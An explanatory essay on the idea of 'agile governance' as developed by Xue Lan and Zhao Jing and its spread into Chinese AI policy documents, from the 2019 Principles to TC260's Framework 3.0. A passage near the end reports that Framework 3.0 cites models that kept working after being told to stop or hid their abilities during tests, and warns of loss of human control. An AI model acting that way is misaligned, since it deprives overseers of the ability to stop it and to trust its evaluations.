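# Xue Lan and Zhao Jing's "Agile Governance" and Chinese Thinking on AI Regulation

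## The problem of regulating fast-changing industries, and where the idea came from

"Toward Agile Governance" (走向敏捷治理) is an article on how a state should regulate industries that change faster than its rules. Xue Lan and Zhao Jing, public policy scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published it in August 2019 in the journal *Chinese Public Administration*. By agile governance (敏捷治理) they mean regulating early, lightly and in revisable steps, in cooperation with the regulated firms, instead of waiting for complete rules. They write about emerging industries in general, meaning new lines of business whose path, risks, returns and market confidence are still highly uncertain. The article matters for artificial intelligence because Chinese official documents on AI use the same term and Xue chairs the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (hereafter the Expert Committee),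 which China's science ministry set up in 2019.

Xue holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University. He helped run Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, part of that time as dean, and is now dean of the university's Schwarzman College. In the 2026 podcast episode *Agile Governance*, Kaiser Kuo introduced him as one of the concept's intellectual architects in Chinese policymaking. Zhao has since applied the idea in other fields, first in a 2021 study of several Chinese cities with Xue and Wu Guansheng, and then in *Dealing with Challenges of Uncertainty* (2023), a work on algorithms with Jia and Fu.

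### The pacing problem

Scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the lag between a technology's development and the rules meant to govern it. Xue explained to Kuo that careful regulators normally gather all the evidence, draft a comprehensive rule, consult experts and interested parties, and take the rule through due process. By the time they finish, a technology like AI has already changed.

A ride-hailing case in China shows the effects of this lag. In *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, an article on the law of regulating the digital economy, the legal scholar Liu Quan (2022) describes the case of Chen Chao, who carried passengers in Jinan through a ride-hailing app. The city's passenger transport authority fined Chen 20,000 yuan for running a taxi without a permit and confiscated the takings. The appeal court agreed that Chen had run an unlicensed taxi but cancelled the penalty. The judges reasoned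 that when a new service meets a social need and encourages innovation, a court weighing its harm has to consider public feeling as well as the existing law. Liu thinks the conduct was illegal under the existing rules but did little damage, so a heavy fine was disproportionate.

National rules for ride-hailing followed in 2016. Until then, almost anyone with a car and a driving licence could sign up with a platform, and the platforms fought price and subsidy wars. The transport ministry and six other departments required three permits, one each for the platform, the driver and the vehicle. Some local governments added conditions on drivers' household registration and schooling, and on cars' number plates and engine size. According to Liu, this went too far, and many ride-hailing cars kept operating illegally.

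Besides slow drafting, there is the risk that officials stifle a new business by stretching old rules to cover it. But if they leave it alone and something goes badly wrong, they may be blamed for lax enforcement. Liu thinks harsh accountability makes this worse, since some agencies would rather over-regulate than have a later inquiry find them too lenient.

Regulation lagged behind new technology long before AI, and in a 2026 speech, *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue gave the car as an example. For its first decade or two, the car was a toy for a few wealthy people, driven on roads built for carriages. Driving licences, traffic lights and traffic laws came mostly between 1910 and 1945, alongside highways, petrol stations and car insurance. Societies had decades to work out those rules. Frontier AI models, as Xue told Kuo, are now replaced within months and sometimes weeks, and they seem likely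 to affect almost every area of life.

In an October 2019 lecture, summarised in Tongji University's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and Agile Governance* (2021), Xue said that China came late to the first three industrial revolutions and so could limit their ill effects by drawing on other countries' experience. China is now among the leaders in certain new technologies, so it has fewer foreign rules to copy in those fields.

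### Four neighbouring ideas

Agile governance partly means expecting less of a first rule. "You can't be comprehensive. You can't be accurate on everything," Xue told Kuo. It also changes how regulators treat firms, which Xue wants officials to stop seeing as the enemy in a game of cat and mouse. Regulators also choose their governance tools differently, using lighter ones, such as guidance and talks with firms, before licences, fines and bans.

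Agile governance can sound like deregulation because both aim to avoid slow, heavy procedure, and Kuo asked Xue about the resemblance. Deregulation removes controls, however, whereas Xue wants to keep what he calls "the function of governance" and achieve it by quicker, less official means. Jia and colleagues likewise describe the agile governance of algorithms as a third path between tolerant self-regulation by firms and strict supervision by the state. An outsider may still struggle to tell agile governance from deregulation in a given case, because a quiet conversation between an agency and a company leaves little trace. Under agile governance, the agency would keep watching the company and tighten its demands when trouble appears.

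Inclusive and prudent regulation (包容审慎监管) is closer to agile governance. It is the Chinese policy of giving new kinds of business time and room for trial and error, and intervening in proportion to public risk. The policy predates the 2019 article. Liu finds the idea in a State Council work plan of May 2016 and the first explicit wording in a document of January 2017. Binding national regulations on the business environment have also included it since January 2020. Like agile governance, it assumes that nobody can yet predict how a new industry will develop, and that early mistakes are tolerable if they stay small.

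When a business's direction is still unclear, Liu advises the government to put off writing rules, leave the market room and monitor the risks. Some authorities set a formal observation period; in 2018, Jilin province announced one of one to two years for certain new firms. Under agile governance, the regulator would start shaping the industry during that time. The difference is one of emphasis, since officials following central guidance on observation periods are also meant to deal with problems as they arise, and Liu cites Xue and Zhao with approval. But waiting has gone badly before. China's first online peer-to-peer lending platform opened in 2007 under a tolerant regime, the sector grew wildly, and in 2018 a wave of platform failures left investors with heavy losses. Liu attributes this to regulation that was too inclusive and not prudent enough.

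Adaptive regulation, a term from Western legal scholarship, deals with the same shortage of knowledge by planning for revision. The regulator issues a rule, reviews it at set intervals or after it has taken effect, and updates it as evidence arrives. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper published by George Washington University, recommends this as the default for emerging technologies because information about them is poor at first and they keep changing. Agile governance also assumes that a first rule will need correcting, but it adds a view about how regulators and firms should treat each other. Planned review does not require such a view, since an agency could revise its rules every two years and remain on hostile terms with the companies it oversees.

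The word "agile" comes from software. *The future of agile government* describes agile software development as the work of small, self-organising teams that include customers and deliver working pieces of a product in quick increments. Its founding text, the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* of 2001, was a reaction against the older practice of planning an entire program before building any of it. Agile governance keeps the short cycle of trying something, hearing from those affected and correcting it. But a software team answers to a customer who wants the product, while a regulator has coercive power over firms that may not want the rule and owes protection to people who take no part in the discussions.

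The term "agile government" can also cause confusion, because many writers use it to discuss how offices run their own work. *Social affordances of agile governance* (Mergel, 2023), for example, describes public administrations that plan projects in short sprints and revise them after feedback. A ministry could work this way without changing how it regulates industry.

### The World Economic Forum's white paper

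In *超大城市敏捷治理的路径及其优化研究*, a 2023 study of city management in Shanghai, the Chinese public administration scholars Gu Limei and Song Yeqin trace agile thinking beyond software to manufacturing in the 1990s, where it meant a company's ability to adjust quickly to unexpected market conditions. Citing a 2015 conference paper, they credit Alexandre Luna and colleagues with formally combining "agile" with "governance".

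Also in 2015, a council of the World Economic Forum published "A Call for Agile Governance Principles". According to Mergenthaler, Landale and Guthrie's *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, the council modelled its text on the software manifesto. It ranked outcomes above rules, responding to change above following a plan, participation above control, and self-organisation above centralisation. A Chinese ministry would be unlikely to adopt the last of these priorities. Hua's *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China* mistakenly credits the Forum's better-known 2018 white paper with the first use of the concept, which already appeared in these earlier texts.

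Later writers nevertheless quote the white paper's version. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) defines the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", and adds that making policy is no longer a job for governments alone. A second sentence of the definition describes a continual readiness to meet change and learn from it while contributing to "actual or perceived end-user value". The Forum's web page gives the publication date as 24 April 2018, but the text is some months older. *How governance is changing in the 4IR* (Elmi and Davis, 2018), an article for the Davos meeting that January, already used the definition and listed the white paper as a January publication.

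Elmi and Davis wanted to shorten the lag that forces policymakers to react to new technologies instead of anticipating them. This lag is the pacing problem. According to Urenio Watch's summary, *Agile Governance Reimagining Policy-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), the white paper's remedies include policy labs, where officials try out prototypes of a policy, and regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator opened the first such sandbox in 2015, and China's central bank began its own trials in 2019.

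The Forum's definition gives regulators little practical guidance. Few governments would admit that their policymaking is rigid or unsustainable, and the definition doesn't cover when a regulator should intervene or how forcefully. Xue and Zhao use a narrower definition that deals with a state and the firms in a new industry. They commit to more specific recommendations, calling for early action, cooperation, and the use of light tools first.

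Xue and Zhao likely took the term from the Forum, though it has not been established whether their 2019 article cites the Forum's white paper. Xue certainly knew the white paper's definition by October 2019, when he gave a lecture two months after the article. Tongji University's summary of the lecture describes agile governance as an "adaptive, people-oriented, inclusive and sustainable policy-making model" that makes "actual or perceived contributions to public value". This is almost the Forum's wording, with the public in place of the end user. Gu and Song also describe the white paper and the article in nearly the same phrase, as a set of flexible, fluid or adaptive actions or methods, but that phrase is their own paraphrase.

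The order of events in 2018 and 2019 was as follows:

- **April 2018:** The World Economic Forum posts its white paper, which carries a January date.
- **February or March 2019:** China's science ministry sets up the Expert Committee, with Xue as chair. Sources differ on the month.
- **17 June 2019:** The Expert Committee issues eight non-binding principles for responsible AI (hereafter the 2019 Principles), the eighth of which is agile governance.
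- **August 2019:** Xue and Zhao publish "Toward Agile Governance".

The Expert Committee cannot have taken its eighth principle from the published article, which appeared two months later. Xue contributed to both texts, so they may well draw on the same thinking. Both could also have drawn on the Forum's white paper, which was already available.

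## The argument of the article and its 2024 sequel

Xue and Zhao base their argument on the uncertainties a regulator faces in an emerging industry. The industry's path is uncertain because nobody can say which product or business model will win. Its risks and returns are also uncertain, since there is little experience to estimate them from. They count market confidence as uncertain too, presumably because investors and customers are still making up their minds and a clumsy official announcement could scare them off.

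Because of these uncertainties, ordinary rules may come at the wrong time or fit poorly. Liu Quan gives two examples of the timing problem. When the messaging app WeChat was new, people worried about online speech, mobile payments and the small traders selling through it. The government chose to watch before regulating, and a large industry grew up around the app. Facial recognition also spread for years without dedicated rules. The Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation on it in July 2021, and legislators passed a personal information law that August, but by then organisations had collected a great deal of face data. Liu wonders whether the state had been too lenient, since people cannot change their faces after a leak.

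A regulator that waits can also lose the chance to act at all. Liu warns that once a technology is stable and widely used, the public may resist regulation even where the harm is plain. That is a good reason to act early, but early rules are also the most likely to be wrong, so Xue and Zhao want them to be light and easy to revise.

They conclude that regulators must rethink the assumptions in existing law, how they assess risk, and how they balance competing interests. Governance of a new industry should then differ from traditional governance in its principles, relationships and tools. They want the state to act early, cooperate with firms and try light tools first.

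The premises don't quite justify agile governance. Someone who accepts all the uncertainty could still favour banning a technology until its makers show that it is safe, or leaving it alone until serious harm is very likely. Liu describes both attitudes, traces them to pessimism and optimism about technology, and doubts that anyone can reconcile them. To favour agile governance, one also has to believe that most early mistakes are reversible and that regulators can learn from firms faster than they can learn alone. That seems reasonable for shared bicycles, whose worst early nuisance was bad parking, but much less so for face data.

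### Speed, partnership and light tools

In his June 2026 conversation with Kuo, Xue called "agile" and "governance" a strange combination, because governance brings to mind something official, formal and slow. He said speed is something to learn from other spheres, such as industry.

The change of principle is that regulators should prefer a timely rule to a complete one. Gu and Song, summarising the 2019 article, add that agile governance does not sacrifice rigour, effectiveness or representativeness for speed. That is hard to reconcile with Xue's admission that a fast rule cannot be accurate on everything, unless the rigour is supposed to come from later corrections. In that case, it depends largely on officials making those corrections. Yao Xu of Fudan University similarly calls for "moving fast in small steps" on AI legislation in Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial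 Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026).

One possible reason for treating firms as partners is that they know things the state doesn't. Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式AI治理* ("distributed" AI governance), argues that regulators understand particular settings far less well than the people and organisations working in them. Jia and colleagues go further, arguing that neither side knows enough about algorithms, which they call "joint ignorance". They add that the goals of regulation are vague and that the parties depend on one another, so they recommend joint learning, peer review and repeated feedback. Their cases are synthetic media, software that scores the risk of crime, and recommendation algorithms. If ignorance really is shared, treating regulation as a game of cat and mouse makes little sense, because firms aren't hiding the answer from the state.

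Britain also treats firms this way, according to Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025). In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, they compare national approaches to AI and find "partner-style" regulation in both China and Britain. They contrast it with a parental style in the European Union, which puts basic rights first and relies on strong rules, and a night-watchman style in the United States, which leaves more room for innovation.

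Light tools burden regulators and companies less than fines or bans do, and are easier to reverse. Ride-hailing offers some evidence on whether they change what companies do.

### Ride-hailing as an illustration

As the Chen Chao case showed, existing law could produce a penalty that a court would not uphold. The law treated anyone carrying paying passengers as a taxi operator. In a 2016 symposium, *On Legal Issues in the Regulation of Car Reservation via the Internet*, Fu Weigang argued that taxi rules would suit app-booked cars badly because the two services differ in technology and business model. The national rules of 2016 kept the taxi model anyway. Shen Fujun (2016), in *网络预约出租车经营服务行政许可设定权分析*, a legal analysis of those rules, traced their permits to a 2004 State Council decision that could create only temporary licences. Shen wanted a proper regulation covering both taxis and ride-hailing.

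A fresh risk assessment would have examined which dangers were new and which the market could handle. A teaching case from Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, *互联网+约租车模式的“合法化”之路*, lists passenger safety, drivers' qualifications, methods of competition and congestion among the concerns. Gao Qinwei, another contributor to the symposium, thought the market could handle most of the problems and the state should step in only where both the market and self-regulation had failed. An agile regulator could ask the platforms for accident and complaint records and see which problems persisted, without having to decide in advance which ones the market would solve.

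The balance of interests was the most contentious part. Fu argued that the transport ministry's October 2015 draft mainly protected the taxi trade while reducing passengers' choice. Wu Tao, the third contributor, suggested changing the taxi industry instead, by ending limits on the number of taxis and the system that ties them to taxi companies. Regulators who consider only how to fit a newcomer into the existing rules will probably miss that option.

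Shanghai came closest to the approach Xue and Zhao recommend. While many local governments waited or cracked down, Shanghai moved from treating ride-hailing as illegal to working with it. According to the Tsinghua case, it gave Didi Kuaidi China's first licence for a ride-hailing platform on 8 October 2015, two days before the ministry published its draft. In May 2016 Didi and a local taxi company, Haibo, began a trial of special number plates. So the city acted before it had complete rules, and it worked with both the newcomer and an incumbent. The resemblance is only partial, however, because the city's main tool was a licence, and lighter tools were available.

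Shanghai's change of course may also owe less to agile thinking than to the platforms' strength, and it can be hard to tell from outside whether a regulator has learned quickly or given in. In *双重涌现与网约车的市场地位获得* (2024), a sociological study of how ride-hailing won legal standing, Zhang Zhaoshu and Wang Chaoyang argue that the platforms first created a huge market outside the existing rules. They argue that this market then gained broad social support, and that the market and its supporters together pushed the state towards acceptance.

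Liu Ruoxuan and Fan Bo (2023) directly tested light tools in this industry. In *行政检查、行政约谈能提升平台规制的效果吗？*, they compared two ways of regulating ride-hailing platforms, official talks and inspections. They scored the sentiment of posts on the social network Weibo and looked for a break in the trend when officials intervened. Both methods improved sentiment at the time, but neither had a lasting effect. The result for inspections was more robust. Public sentiment is an imperfect measure, since passengers may complain less without being any safer. Still, the findings suggest that talks work best when backed by firmer measures, and Liu and Fan recommend using both methods together.

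### Capture by industry

A regulator who relies on firms for information and thinks of them as partners may end up serving them, which scholars call regulatory capture. In The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), Alice Zhu, a partner at the law firm Fangda Partners in Hong Kong, reports that some influential technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies in China. This doesn't prove capture, because regulators circulate drafts partly to hear such complaints. The lobbying becomes worrying if regulators listen only to the influential companies.

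Liu sees the danger in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and firms work unusually closely, and wants an independent third party to judge the results. Scholars who advise the state can also have close ties to industry. Xue's Institute for AI International Governance and Alibaba Group together wrote a consultation draft, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, on global AI governance and China's approach to it. A company with AI products to sell therefore helped write proposals for governing them. Joint authorship doesn't make the paper wrong, and Alibaba's staff know things about large models that few professors do.

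Xue and Zhao's best reply is that keeping firms at a distance doesn't prevent capture either. A regulator who avoids the industry still has to learn about it from someone. Liu points out that licensing can breed corruption, since a weak firm may try to buy a permit it couldn't earn. Fu complained that in the case of the 2015 ride-hailing draft, ordinary rule-making had benefited established taxi interests.

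In Jiang Xiaojuan's proposal, the state would rely less on dealing with individual firms. Groups of firms and developers would adopt common rules and verify compliance by technical means. Reputation, competition and the opinion of fellow engineers would give members reasons to comply. The state would reserve coercion for AI conduct that causes serious safety or ethical problems. This reduces the regulator's work, but a group of firms can also write rules that suit its members.

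The reply therefore shows that capture is a general problem without showing how an agile regulator would avoid it. Some safeguards are compatible with agile governance. Liu recommends reviewing each measure for its effect on competition, which would help when a large platform's suggestions happen to shut out smaller rivals. Zhu Junhua (2026), in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, maps the stakeholders in Chinese AI policymaking and then their interactions. An agency could publish a similar map of its own consultations, which would also help by showing who takes part.

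### Revisable rules and predictable law

Businesses also need to know what the law will require of them next year. Liu raises this problem about inclusive and prudent regulation, which, like agile governance, gives officials wide discretion over new industries. The phrase has no fixed legal meaning, so two agencies may treat the same violation differently. The policy also calls for treating firms differently at different stages of development. Local protectionism may make it even harder for a company operating in several provinces to plan. Liu fears that, at worst, officials will enforce the law selectively, in sudden campaigns, or to raise revenue.

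The worry applies at least as strongly to agile governance, which calls for officials to intervene early, often informally, and then to change course. *包容审慎监管的行政法理与中国实践*, a legal study of inclusive and prudent regulation, finds that local governments often fail to balance leniency with prudence, and links this failure to China's development-first model of the state. It also stresses that such flexible regulation works well only with a fairly mature system of administrative law and capable agencies.

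One defence of revisable rules is that a fixed rule may offer less certainty than it seems to. Chen could not have predicted the court's decision from the wording of the taxi law, and drivers who broke the 2016 rules could not tell from the text alone whether an inspector would act. It is fairer to compare revisable rules with the way officials apply an outdated rule in practice.

Regulators can also fix some rules and leave others flexible. In a March 2026 interview with China Daily, a former vice-minister described agile governance as putting up road signs and guardrails, with red lines for safety. A company would then know the outer limits even if the guidance within them changed. Liu would add published lists of minor violations that officials will not punish. Shanxi province issued such a list in 2021, covering 81 kinds of market-regulation penalty.

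For new measures, Liu proposes an impact analysis in four steps:

1. Officials settle the purpose of the measure, taking account of economic conditions, public expectations and the cost of regulating.
2. They check that the measure has a real connection with that purpose.
3. Among equally effective options, they choose the one that burdens firms least.
4. They compare its harms and costs with its benefits, and drop it if these are out of proportion.

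Officials would publish the analysis and let those affected challenge it, and courts would review both rules and enforcement. A firm still could not foresee every decision, but it would know how officials were supposed to reach one. These safeguards largely answer the objection for written rules. The lightest tools, such as informal talks, are the hardest to reconcile with predictable law because they may leave a court nothing to review.

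### From a principle to a toolbox

Much of the literature on agile governance offers officials only a list of virtues. Wang Songlei (2025), in *迈向敏捷治理*, for example, describes the agile governance of AI as people-centred, balanced, flexible in its responses, constantly adjusting and collaborative. Few officials would disagree with this description, but it would help few of them make a decision. The 2021 study of Chinese cities by Zhao, Xue and Wu is a little more practical. Gu and Song report that it breaks agile governance down into what the state governs, at what tempo, by what methods and in what relationship with others. These headings are useful, but officials still have to work out what each one means in practice.

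*Ecosystem Transition and System Innovation of Inclusive Regulation for Emerging Industries* studies Nanjing's long-term rental market, where rental companies collapsed. It finds that lenient regulation helped firms such as Danke Apartment to grow, but that when a major outside shock hit, regulatory methods had not kept up and the responsible agencies coordinated poorly. The agencies could not have learned from advice to be flexible which warning sign should end the leniency, or who should act on it.

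Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao took up the problem in *Agile Governance Practices in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which appeared in the same journal as the 2019 article. They acknowledge a consensus in favor of agility in AI governance, but say that systematic guidance on achieving it is still lacking. They trace the problem to the bureaucratic hierarchies in which regulators work. These hierarchies are inherently poor at coping with uncertainty and with tensions between institutions, so urging officials to think differently isn't enough.

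The three scholars propose classification instead. They compare how AI develops in different fields and how other countries govern it, and from this derive a set of dimensions for classifying risk and a matching range of policy tools. An official would first classify an AI application by the characteristics of its industry, then choose a combination of tools for that class. This suits government agencies, which may be bad at improvising but are used to sorting cases and applying a set procedure to each kind.

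Classifying the uses of a technology lets a regulator be strict with one use without stopping the others. Initial coin offerings, in which a start-up raises money by issuing digital tokens, are an example. Chinese agencies banned them all in 2017. Liu describes how Singapore and Australia instead looked at the rights each token carried and regulated it as a share, a stake in an investment scheme or a bond. Liu doubts that the blanket ban was the most suitable measure.

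Classification is hard to reconcile with the 2019 argument, however, because nobody can reliably sort an emerging industry's products by risk if the risks are unknown. The 2024 article partly resolves this by starting from the industry's characteristics, since an official can often see who uses a product and how quickly it is spreading before anyone can estimate the harm. Rough classes also require less knowledge than detailed rules. But the same language model can write a poem or suggest a medical diagnosis, so one product may belong in several classes. The classes will also become outdated as the technology changes, and the pacing problem will return when regulators have to update the toolbox.

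Officials also need to know when to move from one tool to another. In *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究*, a study of electric and other new-energy cars, Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi (2026) tie the choice to an industry's maturity. They propose sandboxes to contain unknown risks while a technology is breaking through, and "trigger-based" regulation for the risks that remain once it has matured. A trigger agreed in advance, such as a set level of debt, might have prompted Nanjing's agencies to act sooner.

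In *From Static to Agile*, Lü Yue, Chen Xu, Peng Zixuan and a colleague (2026) compared AI sandboxes in nine countries and found that their design is still exploratory. Governments differ on what legal authority a sandbox needs, where its boundaries lie and how to run it. An official who picks a sandbox from the toolbox will have to settle these questions before any firm can enter.

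## Agile governance in Chinese official documents

The Expert Committee had already endorsed agile governance for AI when Xue and Zhao published their article. It is the last of the 2019 Principles, which DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) gives in English:

1. Harmony and friendliness
2. Fairness and justice
3. Inclusivity and sharing
4. Respect for privacy
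5. Security, safety and controllability
6. Shared responsibility
7. Open collaboration
8. Agile governance

Most of these principles concern how AI and the people who build it should behave. Liu (2019) noted in a launch-day report, *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, that some resemble principles proposed elsewhere. Agile governance, by contrast, concerns the work of governing.

### The eighth principle

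The committee begins the eighth principle by calling for respect for "the natural laws of AI development", presumably to warn against rules that ignore how the technology develops. It says that people who promote AI's innovative and orderly development should also look for the risks it may bring and resolve them. They should keep improving technical methods, management and governance systems, and apply the principles throughout the life cycle of a product or service. They should also keep studying the risks of "increasingly advanced AI" and try to anticipate them.

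Looking for risks early and improving continually fit Xue and Zhao's case for acting early and revising later. The sentence on advanced AI goes further than the article, which deals with emerging industries in general. But the committee left partnership with firms and the preference for light tools out of the eighth principle. The seventh principle lists companies among the parties that should coordinate with one another, but it also lists universities, social organisations and the public.

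Xue and Zhao advise the state, while the committee addresses all "parties related to AI development". A company could follow much of the eighth principle without a regulator by testing its products throughout their life and correcting them.

Even speed is less prominent than the name "agile governance" suggests. DigiChina's translation of the eighth principle does not mention speed, though *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues, 2019) quotes an English version in which people resolve problems "in a timely manner".

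Daly and colleagues completed their international survey eleven days after the committee issued the principles. They called agile governance "a possibly novel inclusion" and interpreted it as a response to slow legislation. This is an inference, since the eighth principle doesn't mention legislation, but it agrees with Xue's later account of the pacing problem. They also compared agile governance with "agile policy-making", a term that the European Union's expert group on AI used for methods such as regulatory sandboxes, though the group did not make agility one of its principles. Daly and colleagues added that the Chinese principles, like AI ethics guidelines elsewhere, had no legal force.

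About a year later, Xue called the 2019 Principles an initial success in an interview (Dou 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). Xue cited the growing number of AI companies with internal policies based on the Principles, and the recognition the Principles had won abroad. This is weak evidence, since Xue chaired the committee and an internal policy is easy to write. In the same interview, Xue complained that companies still needed to collect less user data and protect it better. Privacy is the fourth principle, so some companies had probably changed their policies more than their conduct.

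### The question of influence

Although the published article came too late to influence the principle, Xue is still a likely source of the term. Xue and Zhao may have had a draft by June 2019, since journal articles usually appear months after they are written. But as chair, Xue would not have written the committee's text alone. Daly and colleagues mention reports that outside experts, notably the investor Kai-Fu Lee, sent the committee written submissions.

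The Beijing AI Principles are a closer precedent for the sentence on advanced AI than the article is. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released them in May 2019, a month before the committee acted. According to Daly and colleagues' summary, they called for policy to respond dynamically to AI's rapid development, and for long-term forecasting of the risks from artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The committee may have taken its concern with future AI from these principles, or it may have shared a concern that was common among Chinese AI researchers at the time.

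Later official uses of the term are even harder to trace to the article. The science ministry is one plausible route, since it set up the Expert Committee and in 2021 published the first draft of a national policy on research ethics that uses the term. But according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework*, Gao Lin of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, said that the 2024 AI safety framework developed ideas from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal that China announced in 2023. Gao named agile governance among these ideas. Officials tend to cite other official texts, so Gao's account doesn't rule out an earlier debt to Xue.

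### Research ethics and the first safety frameworks

The later documents differ in authority, but none is a law, and none binds AI companies as the Interim Measures do. Those measures, in force since August 2023, are China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public.

The research ethics policy has the most political weight. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, released the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) on 20 March 2022. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Norms of Science and Technology* (2022) calls it the first national guiding document on the subject. Agile governance is one of the policy's five general requirements. Under it, officials should watch for ethical risks, give early warning, and adjust both "governance methods and ethical norms" as science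 changes. Xue and Zhao wanted rules to be revisable, and the policy extends this to ethical norms.

The two offices told every region and department to carry out the policy. In the Chinese text, an organisation working in a field such as life science, medicine or AI must set up an ethics review committee if its research touches on sensitive areas. The English translation has "or" in place of "if", which makes the duty look broader. People who break the rules can lose their funding and, for a time, their access to state-funded research. Most of this is ordinary prior review, which is slow by design, but the two offices wanted a faster procedure for emergencies such as public health incidents.

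Agile governance then appeared in cybersecurity policy. On 9 September 2024, National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a cybersecurity standards body, published *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*. The second of its four principles is to "identify risks with agile governance". TC260 promises to follow risks as they evolve, adjust its measures swiftly and respond promptly where the government needs to step in. The framework encourages innovation under its first principle, which is about being inclusive and prudent.

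DataGuidance's *China*, an overview of the framework, describes it as neither a mandatory law nor a national standard, but some of its recommendations would be demanding if regulators adopted them. TC260 recommends grading AI systems by risk. It also recommends that developers register systems that pass a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity or serve certain industries, which is a stricter measure than guidance or a talk with the company.

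TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it kept the old structure but refined the types of risk and added principles for grading them. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that the framework emphasizes risk-based agile governance and that leading enterprises helped draft it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that TC260 thanks Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors. Officials therefore wrote the framework in the kind of partnership with firms that Xue and Zhao recommend, which carries the same risk of regulatory capture.

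### National security and the push to adopt AI

Between those two versions, the State Council's information office used the term in a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), released on 12 May. The white paper describes emerging fields as a new frontier of national security and says China will "gradually achieve agile governance" (逐步实现敏捷治理) there, along with rapid and effective responses. The same sentence includes management by class and grade. This is close to classified and graded regulation (分类分级监管), which sorts AI uses by type and level of risk and applies different rules to each class.

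The white paper's section on emerging fields covers biosecurity and nuclear safety as well as AI. Trial and error is poorly suited to nuclear safety, so "agile" here probably means little more than "alert". Von Sydow (2025) explains in *Sources of instability* that Chinese white papers are public communication tools that signal policy. This one imposes no new duties on companies, and the word "gradually" suggests that the government didn't think it had achieved agile governance yet.

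The State Council (2025) used similar language that August in its "AI Plus" opinions, a plan for spreading AI through almost every part of the economy. Its targets include a penetration rate above 70% for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The State Council addressed the plan to provincial governments and ministries, which must carry it out in ways that suit local conditions. In the item on security, it asks them to help form AI governance that is "dynamic, agile, diverse, and collaborative". It doesn't explain the four adjectives, and an official could claim to satisfy them with almost any policy. In a more practical passage on developing AI applications, it calls for better systems for trial and error and for tolerating failure.

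China's five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, is more specific about tools. According to Huang and Qin, it is the first five-year plan to name sandbox and trigger-based regulation for emerging industries. They don't report that it uses the term "agile governance", so it shows official interest in the tools more than in the concept. The plan directs officials only to explore the two methods, leaving their design open.

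Under Huang and Qin's proposal for new-energy cars, a sandbox would limit where a company can test, how many vehicles it can use and for how long. Under trigger-based regulation, officials would set thresholds for accidents, complaints and product defects, and leave companies alone below them. Above a threshold, officials would start with warnings and talks, then set deadlines for correction, and finally order recalls or impose penalties. This is a version of trying light tools first, and its advantage is that companies can know beforehand what will lead to heavier ones.

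### Framework 3.0

TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that specialist institutions, research institutes and companies again took part, under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework's second principle is now "risk-oriented and agile governance". Under this principle, regulators should grade risks by the setting in which people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and then match their measures to the grade. The 2024 article by Xue, Jia and Zhao has a similar two-step method, but grading by risk is common internationally, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the article influenced the framework.

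TC260 also wants a governance mechanism that works by "running alongside" AI (随行伴跑), which comes close to the partnership that Xue and Zhao recommend. The first principle includes sandboxes and room for correcting mistakes. In 2019, Daly and colleagues had treated sandboxes as a difference between European and Chinese agility, but by 2026 Chinese officials were recommending sandboxes too.

The framework is still voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Companies therefore have a practical reason to pay attention to it.

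TC260 now has a separate principle on preventing loss of human control over advanced AI. It cites reports of models that kept working after a user told them to stop, or hid their abilities during tests. In the preface, it also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that the speed and direction of the technology may go beyond what humans can foresee and control. This would be an extreme form of the pacing problem. Revisable rules would help little if the first serious mistake were irreversible, which may be why TC260 deals with loss of control separately.

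### A change of emphasis

The wordings show how the emphasis changed:

| Date | Document | Wording connected with agility |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 2019 Principles | "search for and resolve risks that might arise" |
| March 2022 | Research ethics opinions | "responding quickly and flexibly to the ethical challenges" |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | "swiftly adjusting our governance measures as needed" |
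| May 2025 | National security white paper | "rapid and effective response" (快速有效响应) |
| August 2025 | "AI Plus" opinions | "dynamic, agile, diverse, and collaborative" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | "rapid response" (快速响应) and "running alongside" (随行伴跑) |

From 2022 onwards, the documents put much more emphasis on speed of response, and from 2024 the risks they address are mainly ones of safety and security. But risk was already prominent in 2019, when the Expert Committee put it in the same sentence as innovation and devoted most of the eighth principle to it. Innovation also remains a goal. In Framework 3.0, TC260 says that timely control of risks should better support innovation.

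The change also partly reflects which bodies wrote the documents. The science ministry's committee wrote the first text, while a cybersecurity standards body wrote the frameworks and would have focused on risk regardless of the heading used.

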